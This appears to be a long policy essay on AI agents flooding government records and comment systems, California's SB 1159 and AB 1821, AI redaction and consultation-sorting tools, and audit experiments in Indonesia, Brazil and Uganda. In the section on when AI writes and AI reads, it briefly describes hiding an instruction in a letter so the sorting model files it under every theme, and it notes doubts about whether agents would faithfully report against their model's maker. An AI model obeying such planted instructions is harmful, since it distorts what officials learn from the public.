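CAPTCHAs, the puzzles that ask a visitor to pick out the pictures with a bus in them, are the weakest of these checks. Researchers at ETH Zurich reported in 2024 that their software could solve every picture puzzle in a widely used Google version, and models have improved a lot since. Some services also pay people to solve the puzzles for a dollar or two per thousand, which would add a few hundred dollars to the cost of 180,000 requests. The puzzles still stop crude scripts, such as one that sends a hundred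 requests in a few seconds, but they also stop some blind people and some people with old phones. A resident using an agent can solve the puzzle when the agent gets stuck.

An agency could ask each person who submits a public comment to confirm it by email. If the South Coast air agency had counted only confirmed comments in its test, it would have discarded 170 of the 172 it checked, including some from people who had missed the message or didn't trust it. Asking at the moment of submission would get far more replies, but it would also be easier to cheat, because whoever submits a false comment can supply an email address they control.

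### California's definition of a person

California's SB 1159 is the best-known attempt to deal with AI submissions by law. The Assembly passed it 74–0, and the Senate approved the final version 37–0. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 30 September 2026 (chapter 863, Statutes of 2026), and it should take effect on 1 January 2027. The chaptered text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 1159* (2026), changes seven state laws, which cover public records, legislative records, state open meetings, local open meetings, rulemaking and administrative hearings, environmental review, and the coast. In these laws, words such as "person" and "member of the public" no longer include AI systems, autonomous agents or robots. Companies and associations still count as persons.

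The law does not prohibit a natural person from using AI or an agent to help with "the person's own engagement" with an agency, as long as the volume and frequency are "reasonably consistent with ordinary participation by a natural person". This includes assistive technology for disabled people. A resident who asks an agent to draft a request for invoice 1187 is clearly within that limit.

Senator Christopher Cabaldon, the bill's sponsor, told a hearing in March that "there's nothing to enforce in the bill", according to the transcript published by CalMatters. He said it put no duty on bots or their owners and only freed agencies from treating a bot as a human being, so that a clerk faced with 7,200 synthetic video speakers could move to the next item. That was accurate at the time, but in June the bill gained a section that forbids anyone to knowingly use AI to falsely represent that a natural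 person contacted a government agency. The section sets no penalty and doesn't say who would bring a case.

This ban covers impersonation, the most harmful conduct, but only if the impersonator uses AI. The contractors who put stolen names on comments to the Federal Communications Commission in 2017 needed only a database. CiviClick, the firm behind the South Coast emails, denies having used AI there, and if that's true, the ban would not have applied to the episode that inspired the bill. Supporters have tended to overstate that episode. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1159 (Cabaldon)* (2026) quotes a letter in which associations of cities and counties describe 20,000 AI-generated emails and say "many" of the people contacted knew nothing of them, though only three people said so.

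Excluding AI from the definition of "person" may have little effect. The same committee observed that no agency treats AI as a person now, and found it "not entirely clear what effect this bill will have". The person or company that started an agent can also claim its request as their own. So the law's practical effect is likely to come from its test of "ordinary participation", which it leaves undefined. Oakland Privacy, a local watchdog group that opposed the bill, pointed out that city clerks have always dealt with "gadflies" who turn up every day asking for printouts. Someone who types 27 requests by hand in 27 days is annoying but within their rights, but if an agent types the same 27, the city could argue that the sender has gone beyond ordinary participation.

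A survey of many agencies is a harder case. The First Amendment Coalition, a California press-freedom group, worried about researchers who ask agencies across the state the same question to find out how many do a particular thing. California has 58 counties. A reporter's agent could write to all of them in a minute, which no human could do, but each county would receive only one letter. The exception concerns engagement with "a governmental agency", in the singular, so the better reading is probably that each county should count only the letter it received. That reading would protect the data companies just as well. The exception also covers only natural persons, and a newspaper is usually a company, so a newsroom using an agent would have to rely on still being a "person" under the general definition.

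### How anyone would tell

Critics of SB 1159 mostly asked how an official would know whether AI was involved. The law lets agencies use a "disclosure verification tool" that meets the standard in California's AI Transparency Act. That Act requires developers of AI systems with more than a million monthly users to offer a free tool that checks whether their own system made or altered an image, video or audio clip. These tools may help detect a fake speaker on a video call, but they don't cover text, and records requests and most comments are text.

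Even a perfect detector of AI prose wouldn't show who sent a letter, since the law allows people to write with AI. At the hearing, Cabaldon raised the possibility of biometric systems that confirm someone is human without identifying them, but he didn't endorse such systems.

He also asked what happens to the other 1% of messages if a city tells bots from people correctly 99% of the time. He had described a council that receives 20,000 messages from bots and 2,000 from a union's campaign. At 99% accuracy, the council would let through 200 bot messages and ignore 20 real people. Senator Suzette Martinez Valladares asked whether a city that left out a real comment might violate the writer's First Amendment rights, and Cabaldon agreed that the bill might need a "safe harbor", a rule protecting agencies that make honest mistakes. The signed law has no safe harbor, and it gives people whose comments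 are wrongly ignored no way to object.

Stricter checks on whether a comment or request comes from a real person have their own drawbacks. California's open-meetings law for local bodies lets people comment without giving their names. Oakland Privacy argued that officials could not accurately tell real comments from false ones without invading commenters' privacy. The First Amendment Coalition feared that agencies would "interrogate" people who ask for records, and that a city might declare an inconvenient requester to be an AI. A city that did this to a known resident would presumably lose in court, but the resident would have to sue.

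### Who gets crowded out

Clerks and cities argue that doing nothing about AI-generated requests and comments also shuts people out. Michael Silva, the vice mayor of Vacaville, asked the same hearing to imagine a city clerk who has ten days to answer an AI-generated records request while a shop owner waits for a call about a permit, a reporter's request is delayed, and a mother's letter about a dangerous crossing is buried under 10,000 machine-written comments. Cabaldon described a town of fewer than 10,000 people that receives 30,000 comments two days before a vote and has to find the three or four that came from residents. Deb (2026), writing for Omidyar Network, a philanthropic investor that backed the bill, made the same case about overloaded dockets and inflated support.

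These were illustrations, and the South Coast emails are the closest California has to a real example. The evidence on overall workload is better. A lobbyist for the California State Association of Counties told the Senate Judiciary Committee that its survey found public records requests had risen by nearly 50% in three years and the staff time needed to answer them by 56%. If both figures are right, the time per request rose by only about 4%, so almost all the extra work came from the larger number of requests. The association supported AB 1821 and had an interest in showing large increases. The requests that the bill's supporters cited as abuses didn't need AI to write them either. In one, somebody asked for Bay Area officials' emails to train an AI product, and in another a prankster asked Fresno County for five years of emergency-call records and never followed up.

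Press and transparency groups accept that some requesters behave badly. David Snyder, who directs the First Amendment Coalition, told CalMatters that agencies can already refuse "unduly burdensome" requests, and that it makes no sense to rewrite the law so that records are harder for everyone to get. This is a strong objection to the June draft of AB 1821, under which a resident who replied slowly to an email could be treated as a commercial requester. It is weaker when agencies receive many small requests, none of which is unduly burdensome by itself.

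One-off identity checks are unfair to people who rarely make requests. Suppose registering on a portal and proving an address takes 30 minutes. A company that then sends 1,000 requests has spent less than two seconds on each, while a resident with one question has spent the whole half hour on it. Herd and Moynihan's work on administrative burden suggests that the people who give up will be those with the least time and confidence. An agent can do most of the registration, so the check may end up favouring people who use AI. A charge that starts at zero and rises with the hours of work each sender causes would be fairer, although a tenant who needs inspection reports that take ten hours to produce would still have to pay unless the agency waived the charge.

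California ended up only giving agencies more time. Pacheco removed the fees and court petitions from the bill on 25 June, after hostile editorials and opposition from dozens of groups. The First Amendment Coalition, the state ACLU and two other groups then took neutral positions. Newsom signed the remaining bill, now chapter 899, on the same day as SB 1159. An agency used to have 10 calendar days to decide whether to release records, and could take up to 14 more in unusual circumstances, such as a very large request or a cyberattack. Both periods now run in business days. A request that arrives on Monday 5 April 2027 will need a decision by 19 April instead of 15 April, or by 7 May instead of 29 April if the agency extends the deadline. These deadlines apply only to the decision, and the records can come later.

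The Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 1821 (Pacheco)* (2026) acknowledged that advocates had complained for years about slow agencies, but treated it as fair that deadlines should not run over weekends, when offices are shut. Disability Rights California told the committee that the change would "normalize delay". A few extra days will help a clerk who is busy for a week, but an office that receives more requests each month than it can close will fall just as far behind, with fewer of its answers officially late.

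## Answering more requests with more capacity

An office with a growing backlog has to spend less time on each request, or get fewer that need individual work, because longer deadlines don't shrink the backlog. The office in the earlier example, which receives 114 requests a month and closes 100, would keep up if the average request took about 12% less time. Software can save some of that time, and so can publishing the records people keep asking for.

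### Search and redaction in FOI offices

To answer an FOI request, staff find the records, remove duplicates, read the rest and redact (black out) the exempt passages. Removing duplicates is the easiest step to automate. An email to 20 officials may sit in 20 mailboxes, and a simple program can leave one copy to review. The Department of Justice's *Summary of Agency Chief FOIA Officer Reports for 2025* says many agencies count such tools among their best practices.

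In early 2025, 18.6% of US federal agencies told the federal FOIA ombudsman that they used AI or machine learning to process requests (OGIS, 2025). These tools could be anything from search software that ranks results to systems that suggest redactions. British authorities seem further behind. For *AI-Driven Document Redaction in UK Public Authorities*, Chen (2025) sent FOI requests to 44 of them and found that one used AI for redaction. Half had no formal redaction policy.

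Redacting records can be tedious. A Georgia school district tried to charge a journalist nearly $3,000 for 80,000 pages because staff had spent 113 hours blacking out the names of children and librarians, according to the Washington Examiner opinion piece *Artificial intelligence and the new era of government transparency* (2026). At 700 tokens a page, Claude Fable 5.2 could read the same pages for about $450, although someone would still have to check the result.

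The best evidence of time saved comes from the US State Department. Classified records of historical value become public automatically after 25 years unless a reviewer exempts them, so each year the department has to review another year of old diplomatic cables. It trained a model on past decisions by human reviewers. An official says in FedScoop's *How the State Department used AI and machine learning* that, on more than 78,000 cables from 1997, the model agreed with people 97% to 99% of the time and cut staff hours by at least 60%. The tool cost about $400,000 to develop, according to Federal News Network, and people still reviewed decisions throughout.

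The cables suited this method unusually well because the department had years of past yes-or-no decisions about one kind of document. An FOI office deals with emails, contracts and video under nine different exemptions, so it should expect a smaller saving. The agreement rate is also hard to interpret without knowing what share of cables human reviewers release. If they release 95%, a program that released everything would expose every secret and still agree with them 95% of the time.

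### Missed and excessive redactions

Larooij and Graus (2026), in *To Redact, or not to Redact?*, measured errors on one of the hardest exemptions, which protects the advice and opinions that officials exchange before a decision. They used 4,502 sentences from Clinton White House papers, of which human reviewers had labelled 1,291 as protected. They tested a small model that an agency could run on its own computers, since agencies often can't send unreviewed files to an outside company. The version that caught the most found 80% of the protected sentences, but only 54% of the sentences it flagged were protected. Those rates imply roughly these counts:

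| | Protected sentences | Sentences the public should get |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Model would black out | 1,033 | 873 |
| Model would release | 258 | 2,338 |

Without human review, the model would expose a fifth of the protected sentences and hide more than a quarter of the rest. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, a commercial model, did about as well. Both are weak by the standards of late 2026, so a current model would probably make fewer mistakes. But real redaction is harder than this test. The labels marked sentences that are protected in any context, while an FOI officer also has to know whether somebody wrote a sentence before or after the agency made its decision.

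Larooij and Graus argue that missing a sensitive passage is worse than hiding too much. That is right for a child's name or a home address, but less convincing for officials' opinions, because American agencies may withhold records only if they reasonably foresee harm from releasing them, and a requester can't see what has been redacted. An office could set the software to catch every possible name but only suggest redactions of opinions.

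Chen cites research showing that name-masking tools make more errors on names associated with Black, Asian and Pacific Islander people, so people in these groups may be exposed more often. If the Georgia pages contained 20,000 names and the software missed 1%, a random check could estimate that rate but would find few of the 200 missed names. The district could find more of them by searching the finished pages for every name on its enrolment list, which takes a short script and no AI.

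People also make serious mistakes when answering requests. In August 2023 the Police Service of Northern Ireland answered a freedom of information request with a spreadsheet that had a hidden sheet listing the surnames and workplaces of nearly 9,500 officers and staff, some of them at risk from paramilitaries. A program that checked every file for hidden sheets would have found this one.

### Audits of AI used in FOI work

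If software suggested a redaction, the official who approved it may be unable to explain it. *AI Meets FOIA Law* (Coyle, 2026) proposes that the software record the exemption behind every redaction, the search terms it used and every system it searched. Courts expect an agency to show that its search was reasonably likely to find all the relevant records, and reporting that an assistant found 14 emails doesn't show that. Software can keep such a log with little extra work, so a well-designed system could be easier to inspect than a person who searched a mailbox and took no notes.

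A log isn't enough, because a model can give a plausible reason for a redaction that isn't why it flagged the passage, so somebody also has to test the results. According to the Brechner Freedom of Information Project, the legal scholar Ronald Capaldi proposed in 2025 regular audits of the AI that agencies use for FOIA and requiring agencies to explain to the public how they use it. He also wants Congress or the agencies to clarify the trade secrets exemption so that it can't be used to hide procedures that contractors develop.

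This exemption became easier to use in 2019, when the Supreme Court held in *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* that an agency need not show that releasing a company's information would cause the company substantial competitive harm. It is generally enough that the company keeps the information private and the government promised to do the same. MuckRock warns that partnerships with AI companies could therefore shrink what the public can learn. A contractor could treat its instructions for choosing exemptions as confidential, leaving a requester unable to find out why the software hid a page.

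In *AI and FOIA*, Alexander Howard, a former member of the federal FOIA Advisory Committee, suggests a partial answer for tools whose workings can't be published. He calls for "risk-limiting audits" of their results. The method comes from elections, where officials check a random sample of ballots and keep enlarging it until they have strong evidence that the result is right. An FOI audit would need two samples, one of redacted passages to find material the public should have received, and one of released pages to find leaks. An inspector general could check both, but an outsider could check only the released pages.

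### Grouping consultation responses

There is more published evidence on government use of AI to sort public comments. The best-known tool is Consult, built by the Incubator for AI, a UK government team. A language model reads all the answers to a question and proposes a list of themes, such as "costs too much" or "needs stricter licensing". Policy staff edit the list, and the model then assigns each answer to one or more themes. Officials can browse the results on a dashboard.

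The evaluations score how closely Consult's themes match a human reviewer's, using F1, a measure that runs from 0 to 1 and penalises both missing and extra themes. If Consult assigns themes A and B to an answer, and the reviewer thinks A, B and C are right, the score for that answer is 0.8.

*Consult Evaluation* (Makinson, Lowe and colleagues, 2025) reports a score of 0.76 in the first live test, on a Scottish consultation about cosmetic procedures. Reviewers left 60% of the answers unchanged, and the median check took 23 seconds. In a much larger test that followed, on a consultation about disability benefits, 125 people checked 87,738 answers (Incubator for AI, *Consult Evaluation*, 2025). The Department for Transport and the Alan Turing Institute tested a similar tool, CAT.

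| Test | Reviewers saw the AI's answer first | AI against a person | Person against a person |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Consult, cosmetic procedures | Yes | 0.76 | 0.81, from an earlier test |
| Consult, disability benefits | Yes | 0.82 | 0.71 |
| Consult, benefits campaign, first round | Yes | 0.42 to 0.46 | 0.48 |
| CAT, 11 past questions | No | 0.75 | Measured differently |
| CAT, live consultations | Yes | 0.93 | Measured differently |

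The high scores probably overstate how well the tools perform. The Department for Transport's *AI Consultation Analysis Tool (CAT) v1.0 Evaluation* (2025) reports that CAT scored 0.93 when reviewers started from its answers and 0.75 when they worked independently. The two tests used different questions, but some of the gap probably arose because reviewers accepted any answer that looked reasonable. The same tendency would weaken human review of suggested redactions.

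The finding that Consult agreed with reviewers more than reviewers agreed with each other also relies on scores from different rounds, and policy staff gave feedback on the themes in between. In the first round on the campaign's responses, where the comparison is fair, Consult did slightly worse than people.

Even so, 0.75 in an independent test is good, since two careful people often disagree about a paragraph's main point. The errors also mostly cancelled out. In the benefits consultation, people's corrections changed a theme's frequency rank by half a place on average. The Department for Transport estimates that CAT saves 50% to 70% of the cost and time of responding to a medium-sized consultation.

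The tools are worse at identifying points outside a list of themes. In the Scottish test, reviewers marked 793 answers as raising something "other" than the listed themes, while Consult marked 47. Working alone, CAT found about 75% of the themes that people had found. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) found a related weakness in AI summaries of 1,000 opinions, which represented minority views less well than majority ones.

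An American agency has to answer every significant comment, so it needs to catch even rare arguments. *When Models Disagree* (2026) recommends running several models and studying where their answers differ. Staff could read every comment on which the models disagree, along with any that fit no theme.

Sorting by meaning helps with AI-written campaigns because Consult can group differently worded letters under the same theme, but it still counts every letter. Suppose 2,000 people answer a consultation, with 600 mentioning cost and 300 mentioning noise. If a campaign then sends 1,000 differently worded letters about noise, noise becomes the top theme. Makinson and colleagues call theme rankings the key driver of policy recommendations, so an office that uses these tools needs another way to judge how many people raised each theme.

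### Publishing records before anyone asks

mySociety's *Responding to AI-driven demand on public systems* argues that offices should change what a request achieves instead of making it harder to send. Some dealings with government benefit almost nobody except the person involved, such as a claim for a state benefit. Others can benefit everyone. If an FOI answer goes online, the next person who wants it can simply read it, so easier requests partly reduce later demand. mySociety calls this effect self-regulating. It depends on people finding the earlier answer, and an agent that searches before it writes is more likely to find it than a busy resident.

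The US State Department has a "release to one, release to all" policy, so it posts on its website the records it releases to any requester, except records people request about themselves. It added 125,434 records in fiscal 2024. Reporters may dislike their competitors seeing the records at the same time, but a short delay before posting would mostly solve that.

Publishing in advance makes sense for records that many people want, that are the same for everyone and that need little redaction. The FOIA Advisory Committee's *Final Report and Recommendations* (2026) suggests that the law also require agencies to post budgets, organisation charts, significant contracts, agreements between agencies and inspector general reports. Harry Rushworth had to draw his own chart of the British state because the government hadn't published one.

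Purchase records are the clearest case for posting records online. Suppose a town clerk spends 30 minutes on each request for the latest purchase orders, and an hour posting the list each quarter. Posting takes four hours a year, so it saves time if the town gets more than eight requests a year. The clerk of Panton, Vermont, already gets more than that from data companies alone. Some companies would still write without checking the website, but the clerk could reply with a link.

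Personal files, such as the immigration files that most requesters want from Homeland Security, don't fit this approach, because nobody else should see them. The FOIA Advisory Committee instead wants agencies to let people get their own records without going through the FOIA office. Earlier committees had recommended this six times. Many files of former British service personnel could be public, but each mainly interests one family, so scanning them all in advance would be a poor use of money.

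### Forms and request logs

A form, such as one with separate boxes for the record, the dates and the office, can prevent vague requests for "any and all records". The Court Services and Offender Supervision Agency, which supervises people on probation and parole in Washington, gave requesters templates and reported fewer incomplete requests and shorter delays. British authorities can offer a form but can't require it, because a plain email is also a valid request.

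Software could also check a request as someone types it, flag a missing date and search for an earlier release. Companies already sell versions of this. Luke Norris of Granicus, one of the vendors, says in Route Fifty's *How public records requests could help 'fight AI with AI'* that AI could help residents get a request right the first time. Another vendor, Casepoint, advertises a tool that screens requests for "duplicates, bots, and completeness", according to LawFuel's *Casepoint Supercharges FOIA with AI Assistants*. The completeness check seems the most useful of these because it depends only on the request, while a bot check involves guessing who sent it.

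The FOIA Advisory Committee also wants Congress to make agencies publish logs of their requests at least quarterly, in a format that software can read. Each entry would have 13 fields, including the subject, the result, any exemptions cited and the requester's name (except when people ask for their own files). A resident could find a similar request and ask for the same records by tracking number, so the agency wouldn't have to search for them again.

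These logs would also make audits easier. If an office began citing the exemption for internal opinions twice as often in the months after it bought redaction software, anyone could see it. Outsiders could also count how many requests come from data companies, which the official totals don't show. But a public list of names could discourage people with good reasons to be discreet, such as employees asking about their own agency.

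### When AI writes and AI reads

If agents write the requests and comments and other software reads them, the result depends on what the sender gains from writing more. mySociety uses the term "zero sum" for cases where one person's success is another's failure, such as a planning dispute. Suppose a resident's chatbot turns "the new flats will block my light" into ten pages, and the council's software reduces them to the theme "loss of light". The council learns no more than it would have from the original sentence, and both sides have paid for the software.

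The process can also add errors. If the chatbot adds an argument about flood risk that the resident doesn't hold, the council's tool may count it, and officials will then answer an opinion that nobody has. A sender who knows that a model sorts the letters can also write for the model, for example by hiding an instruction to file the letter under every theme. mySociety sees a warning sign in any process that treats volume as a measure of how strongly people feel, because AI makes volume easy to produce. It would prefer a more collaborative planning system that removes the reason to send more, but this would be hard to build because the neighbour and the developer would still want different things.

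FOI requests have less of this problem. A longer request doesn't get a better answer, and if the office's software rewards clear requests, people's agents have a reason to write them. Faster answers could still attract more requests, which would use up some of the time saved. That would be good if the new requesters were people who had given up before, but the office would still need staff to serve them.

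### Why restrictions tend to come first

A legislature can pass a fee or a limit on requests in one session, and most of the burden falls on requesters, who lose money or time. Redesigning how an office handles requests means spending money first and saving time later. The State Department's $400,000 tool handled one kind of document. The Defense Department told the Department of Justice that limited funding, older systems, staff shortages and incompatible platforms made it hard to adopt new technology. Federal FOIA staff described buying software as very difficult, and they kept bringing up ways around the purchasing process in focus groups about other subjects.

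The people who would run the new systems are also leaving. Howard calls it a "historic mistake" to cut FOIA staff and hope that AI makes up the difference. Agencies need staff to test new software, correct it and clean up the records it searches. Nearly half of the agencies in the ombudsman's survey had found records past their retention period while answering a FOIA request, so staff were searching and reviewing files the agency could already have destroyed.

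Many of the changes also need new law. Seven of the FOIA Advisory Committee's 11 recommendations in 2026 are for Congress, including those on request logs and on requiring agencies to fund their FOIA offices well enough to answer on time. The committee can only advise, and agencies and Congress have adopted, at least in part, 35 of the 67 recommendations it made in its first five two-year terms.

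## Whether more scrutiny makes governments more accountable

A released record makes a government more accountable only if somebody notices a problem in it, somebody with power acts on it, and officials then behave differently. AI agents help most with the first step. The best evidence on the other two comes from field experiments in Indonesia, Brazil and Uganda, all of which predate AI agents.

### From a finding to a consequence

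Suppose the English resident's request shows that the council paid invoice 1187 twice and that the paving firm kept the money. An agent can write to the councillors, the external auditor and the local paper within minutes, but any of them may ignore the letter.

| Step | What an agent adds | What the resident still lacks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Noticing | Tests every published payment in an afternoon | Confidential records, such as bank statements |
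| Getting an explanation | Drafts the question and chases the reply | Power to make a supplier answer |
| Being believed | Attaches a source to every claim | The standing of an auditor or a known newspaper |
| Getting someone to act | Finds the right body and writes the complaint | Power to prosecute, dismiss or reclaim money |
| Changing conduct | Repeats the tests next year | A penalty that officials expect to face |

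An invented example shows why the steps after detection matter. Suppose a council makes 1,000 irregular payments, outsiders notice 10% of them, the authorities act on 10% of those, and half of these actions lead to a correction, for a total of five corrections. If agents raise the share noticed to 90% and the authorities still act on 10%, there are 45 corrections. But if the authorities only have staff for ten cases, there are still only five.

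Some findings do stall at this point, as CalMatters' stories about missed votes in California had a year later.

### Auditors and villagers in Indonesia

*Monitoring Corruption* (Olken, 2007) tested whether official auditors or ordinary villagers do more to prevent theft. The experiment covered 608 villages on Java, each about to surface a dirt road with public money. A typical village received about $8,800, more than its usual annual budget.

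To measure theft, engineers dug samples from each finished road to estimate how much material the builders had used. They also checked local prices and asked villagers about wages. Olken compared the estimated cost with the village's accounts, allowing for normal waste, and found that an average of about 24% of the spending was missing.

Before construction began, 283 of the villages learned that government auditors would definitely come and read out their findings at a public meeting. The usual chance of an audit was about 4%. Telling the villages this reduced missing spending by about eight percentage points.

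In an overlapping set of villages, Olken tried to get more residents to monitor the road projects. The team building each road had to explain its spending at an open meeting and get the account approved there before receiving the next instalment. Only 30 to 50 people usually came, most of them from the village elite. Sending out hundreds of invitations raised attendance by about 40%, and some villages also got anonymous comment forms. Neither measure had a statistically significant effect on missing spending overall.

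The invitations did reduce the money missing from wages, but not from materials, which made up about three quarters of the cost. Olken suggests that villagers had a strong personal reason to check wages but could each leave checking materials to someone else. The comment forms helped only where schools handed out all of them, so that village leaders couldn't steer them to their supporters.

Even in villages that expected an audit, almost 20% of spending was missing, and project officials gave more jobs to their relatives, possibly as a safer substitute for stealing. The auditors mostly found procedural faults and seldom anything that would prove a crime, so much of the audits' effect must have come from officials' fear of them.

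### Random audits in Brazil

Since 2003, Brazil's federal government has held public lotteries to choose which municipalities to audit. About 10 to 15 auditors spend around ten days in each place, examining accounts, inspecting public works and hearing complaints from residents. Their reports go to prosecutors, the federal audit court and the local legislature, and a summary goes online and to the media.

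In one town, the auditors found that the local government had paid 5 million reais for a road worth about 1 million. The contractor had no construction experience, had paid another firm 1.8 million to do the work, and had given the mayor's family an apartment.

In *Exposing Corrupt Politicians* (2008), Ferraz and Finan studied 373 municipalities whose mayors could run for a second term in 2004. Because the lottery decided when each municipality was audited, they could compare mayors with the same level of reported corruption whose audits came out before or after the election. For mayors with two corrupt violations, an audit released before the vote cut the chance of re-election by seven percentage points, from roughly 41% to 34%. For mayors with three, it cut the chance by almost 14 points.

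Local radio made these effects stronger. In a municipality with one station and two violations, the mayor's chance of re-election fell by 11 percentage points. Where auditors found no corruption and there was local radio, it rose by 17 points. Averaged over all findings, audits made no significant difference to re-election, apparently because voters assumed that some corruption was normal and reacted only when a mayor was better or worse than they had expected.

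*Do Government Audits Reduce Corruption?* (Avis, Ferraz and Finan, 2018) compared municipalities on their first audit with those that had been audited before, and found that a past audit reduced later corruption by 8% and made legal action 20% more likely. According to *The Impact of Exposing Corrupt Politicians through Government Audits in Brazil*, a summary by J-PAL, a research network that specialises in randomised trials, audits had no detectable effect on mere mismanagement, such as misfiled documents. Corruption also fell in neighbouring towns, but only in those with local radio or television.

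In the researchers' model, about 72% of the reduction comes from officials' fear of legal consequences, and much less from elections. That split depends on the model's assumptions, but another result is consistent with it. The legal effect was largely confined to municipalities with their own judicial district, and audits had less effect where the courts were further away.

### Community monitoring in Uganda

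The strongest evidence that citizens can do this work without official auditors comes from an experiment that Martina Björkman and Jakob Svensson published in 2009. J-PAL's *Community-Based Monitoring of Primary Healthcare Providers in Uganda* describes how local charities worked with 25 rural clinics and their patients, while another 25 clinics served as a comparison. The charities handed out report cards on each clinic's performance and held meetings where residents and staff agreed on a plan.

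A year after the meetings with report cards, staff absence was 13 percentage points lower than the 47% in the comparison clinics. Deaths of children under five were 33% lower, at 97 per 1,000 live births against 144, and most of that gap remained four years later. Meetings without report cards had little effect when the researchers tried them around other clinics. People who had the cards mostly chose problems that they or the staff could fix, such as opening hours, while the others mostly asked for things that only outsiders could provide.

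*Power to the people?* (Donato and Garcia Mosqueira) re-examined the original data and broadly supported the result. *Can Citizen Pressure Be Induced to Improve Public Service Provision?* (Raffler, Posner and Parkerson, 2026) tested a programme modelled on the 2009 one in 187 health centres and 7,288 households, with less encouraging results. Treatment and patient satisfaction improved slightly, but citizens hardly increased their monitoring of staff or pressure on them. Child mortality did not fall significantly after eight or 20 months.

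The 187 centres were part of a larger trial of 376. In its summary of that trial, Innovations for Poverty Action (2018) also doubts that information leads communities to monitor services. Raffler and colleagues think the small improvements came from staff reacting to the programme itself, for example because they felt watched.

They attribute the difference between the two trials mainly to improvements in Uganda's health in the decade between them. The new programme did reduce child deaths in the areas that were still worst off. This is plausible, but the 2009 trial was also much smaller, and small trials are more likely to produce unusually large effects.

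### How far the results carry over

The Indonesian audits are the best reason to expect AI agents to make governments more accountable. They worked by raising the chance that somebody would check, and an agent can raise that chance close to 100% for every payment a council publishes. Agents also reduce the free-rider problem Olken described, because one interested person can now check spending on gravel as well as wages. But the villagers expected auditors who could inspect the road itself, so falsifying the records wouldn't have been enough, whereas a council that expects only its spreadsheet to be checked can make the spreadsheet look normal.

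If the records were public, an agent could detect some of the problems found in Brazil, such as a road that cost five times as much as similar ones. In another town, officials produced fake receipts for 166,000 reais of medical supplies, and the auditors found no record that the goods had ever entered the stockroom. An agent reading the receipts would probably have accepted them.

The Brazilian auditors also had official standing and a direct route to prosecutors, so their results may overstate what a resident could achieve with the same evidence. The role of local radio also complicates Karpathy's hope that agents will help most in places with few reporters. Those places have the most unnoticed problems, but they also have fewer ways to tell voters about them.

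The first Ugandan programme cost about $10,000 per clinic over four years, and most of that went on surveys to collect data that nobody had. An AI agent could write the report card cheaply, but only from figures somebody had already gathered, so it would not have removed the main cost.

All three countries had severe problems at the time. Audits that cut theft from 24% of spending would save far less in a council that loses 1%, and officials in a country with free local newspapers and working courts may already expect someone to check. But those courts and newspapers also make it more likely that someone will act on a real finding. Agents probably help most where these institutions work but lack the time to look for problems, as with small English councils, and least where nobody will act on a finding.

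### Optimists and sceptics

Andy Hall, a political economist at Stanford, argues broadly for optimism in Free Systems' *Building Political Superintelligence*. He imagines giving each citizen an automated delegate that follows council and school board meetings, files public comments and tracks what politicians do between elections. He cites research that found American legislators worked harder where newspapers covered them more closely, which fits the Brazilian finding on radio.

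After repetitive work, agents in Hall's experiments expressed different political views, and small wording changes reversed their recommendations on shareholder votes. So an official who expects agents to read a report could phrase it to mislead them. Hall also asks whether an agent would faithfully file a complaint against the company that runs its model. He treats these as problems that researchers can solve, and says that intelligence alone can't settle conflicts over values.

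The Cicero Institute, an American think tank, argues in *AI Could Lead to a Golden Era of Government Transparency* that access to information divides citizens from officials more than ideology does. It wants anyone to be able to find out what only insiders can now, such as where a tax dollar went and how well the programme it funded performed. An agent can calculate each programme's share of the budget from published accounts, but it can't tell how well a programme performed if no one measured that. Insiders also rely partly on files the public can't see.

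The security technologist Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders are more cautious. Their Schneier on Security essay *Are We Ready to Be Governed by Artificial Intelligence?* calls AI "a power-enhancing technology" that helps both democrats and authoritarians get what they want. Another, *AI in Government*, gives DOGE as an example of AI serving people who wanted to consolidate power. They argue that good results depend on electing leaders who act in the public interest, and on openness about government AI, backed by independent inspectors and the law. They point out that the administration had fired independent inspectors general, the officials best placed to act on what a citizen's agent finds.

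Others may doubt that ordinary citizens will benefit most, even under good rules. A resident may have one question a year, while a company or campaign group has thousands and can use an agent for all of them. Such groups also have lawyers, press contacts and money to sue when an office refuses a request. Data companies already send requests on a scale that no resident would, and the Indonesian comment forms show how quickly a local elite can take over a channel meant for everyone. The first Ugandan programme also worked less well in more unequal communities.

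These views differ mostly over the main obstacle to accountability. If it is understanding the records, Hall is largely right, and easier analysis should change a lot. If it is getting someone to act, easier analysis mainly helps those who already have the power to do that. The field experiments fit the second view better, because information had the most effect where an audit agency, a court or voters could punish someone. The main exception is the first Ugandan trial, where clinic staff could often fix the problem themselves right away.

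### Bulk challenges to voter rolls

Activists who question American voter rolls have already been able to match data easily for a few years. A 2021 Georgia law lets citizens challenge an unlimited number of registrations. Researching these challenges used to take a lot of work, but OPB's *A data tool being used to challenge voter registrations* (2024) describes software called EagleAI that speeds it up by searching several public databases together.

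Its creator, Rick Richards, a retired doctor, now promotes a successor called ELLY, according to *ELLY and Psephos* (2026), a critical report by the voting rights group Campaign Legal Center. ELLY compares voter rolls with address changes, property records and obituaries. One admirer describes it as artificial intelligence, but according to the company's own material it works by matching names, as the resident's agent does with suppliers.

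The voter-roll tool ELLY also flags voters by mistake. *Georgia election board promotes new voter-roll tool ahead of midterms* (Groves, 2026) reports that the tool lacks full birth dates, driving licence numbers and Social Security numbers. When the elections director of Cherokee County tested it, it flagged her own husband as a possible double voter and a board member's living wife as possibly dead. She also checked 50 voters whom it listed at non-residential addresses and found that the list was wrong. Richards acknowledged false positives but said that ELLY "surfaces discrepancies" and leaves election officials to decide how to handle them.

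Private citizens challenged at least 185,232 voter registrations in 2024, and officials clearly accepted at least 5,477 of those challenges, or about 3%. These figures are from a study by the Brennan Center, a left-leaning law institute, described in Colorado Newsline's *Brennan Center report predicts mass voter challenges likely in midterm elections* (2026). Both counts are probably too low because the 42 offices studied had incomplete records. Demos (2024), another left-leaning group, reports that one man in Georgia filed 31,500 challenges in a single year, of which about 200 (0.6%) led to immediate removal.

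Even when officials accept few flags, some of the others may be correct. Protect Democracy's *Analyzing mass voter challenges in 2024* examined about 35,000 challenged records, nearly all challenged on the grounds that the voter had moved. Officials had already marked more than half of these voters as inactive, though federal law makes them wait two election cycles before removing someone whose move is probable but unconfirmed. Many of the flags may have been correct but useless, because officials already knew.

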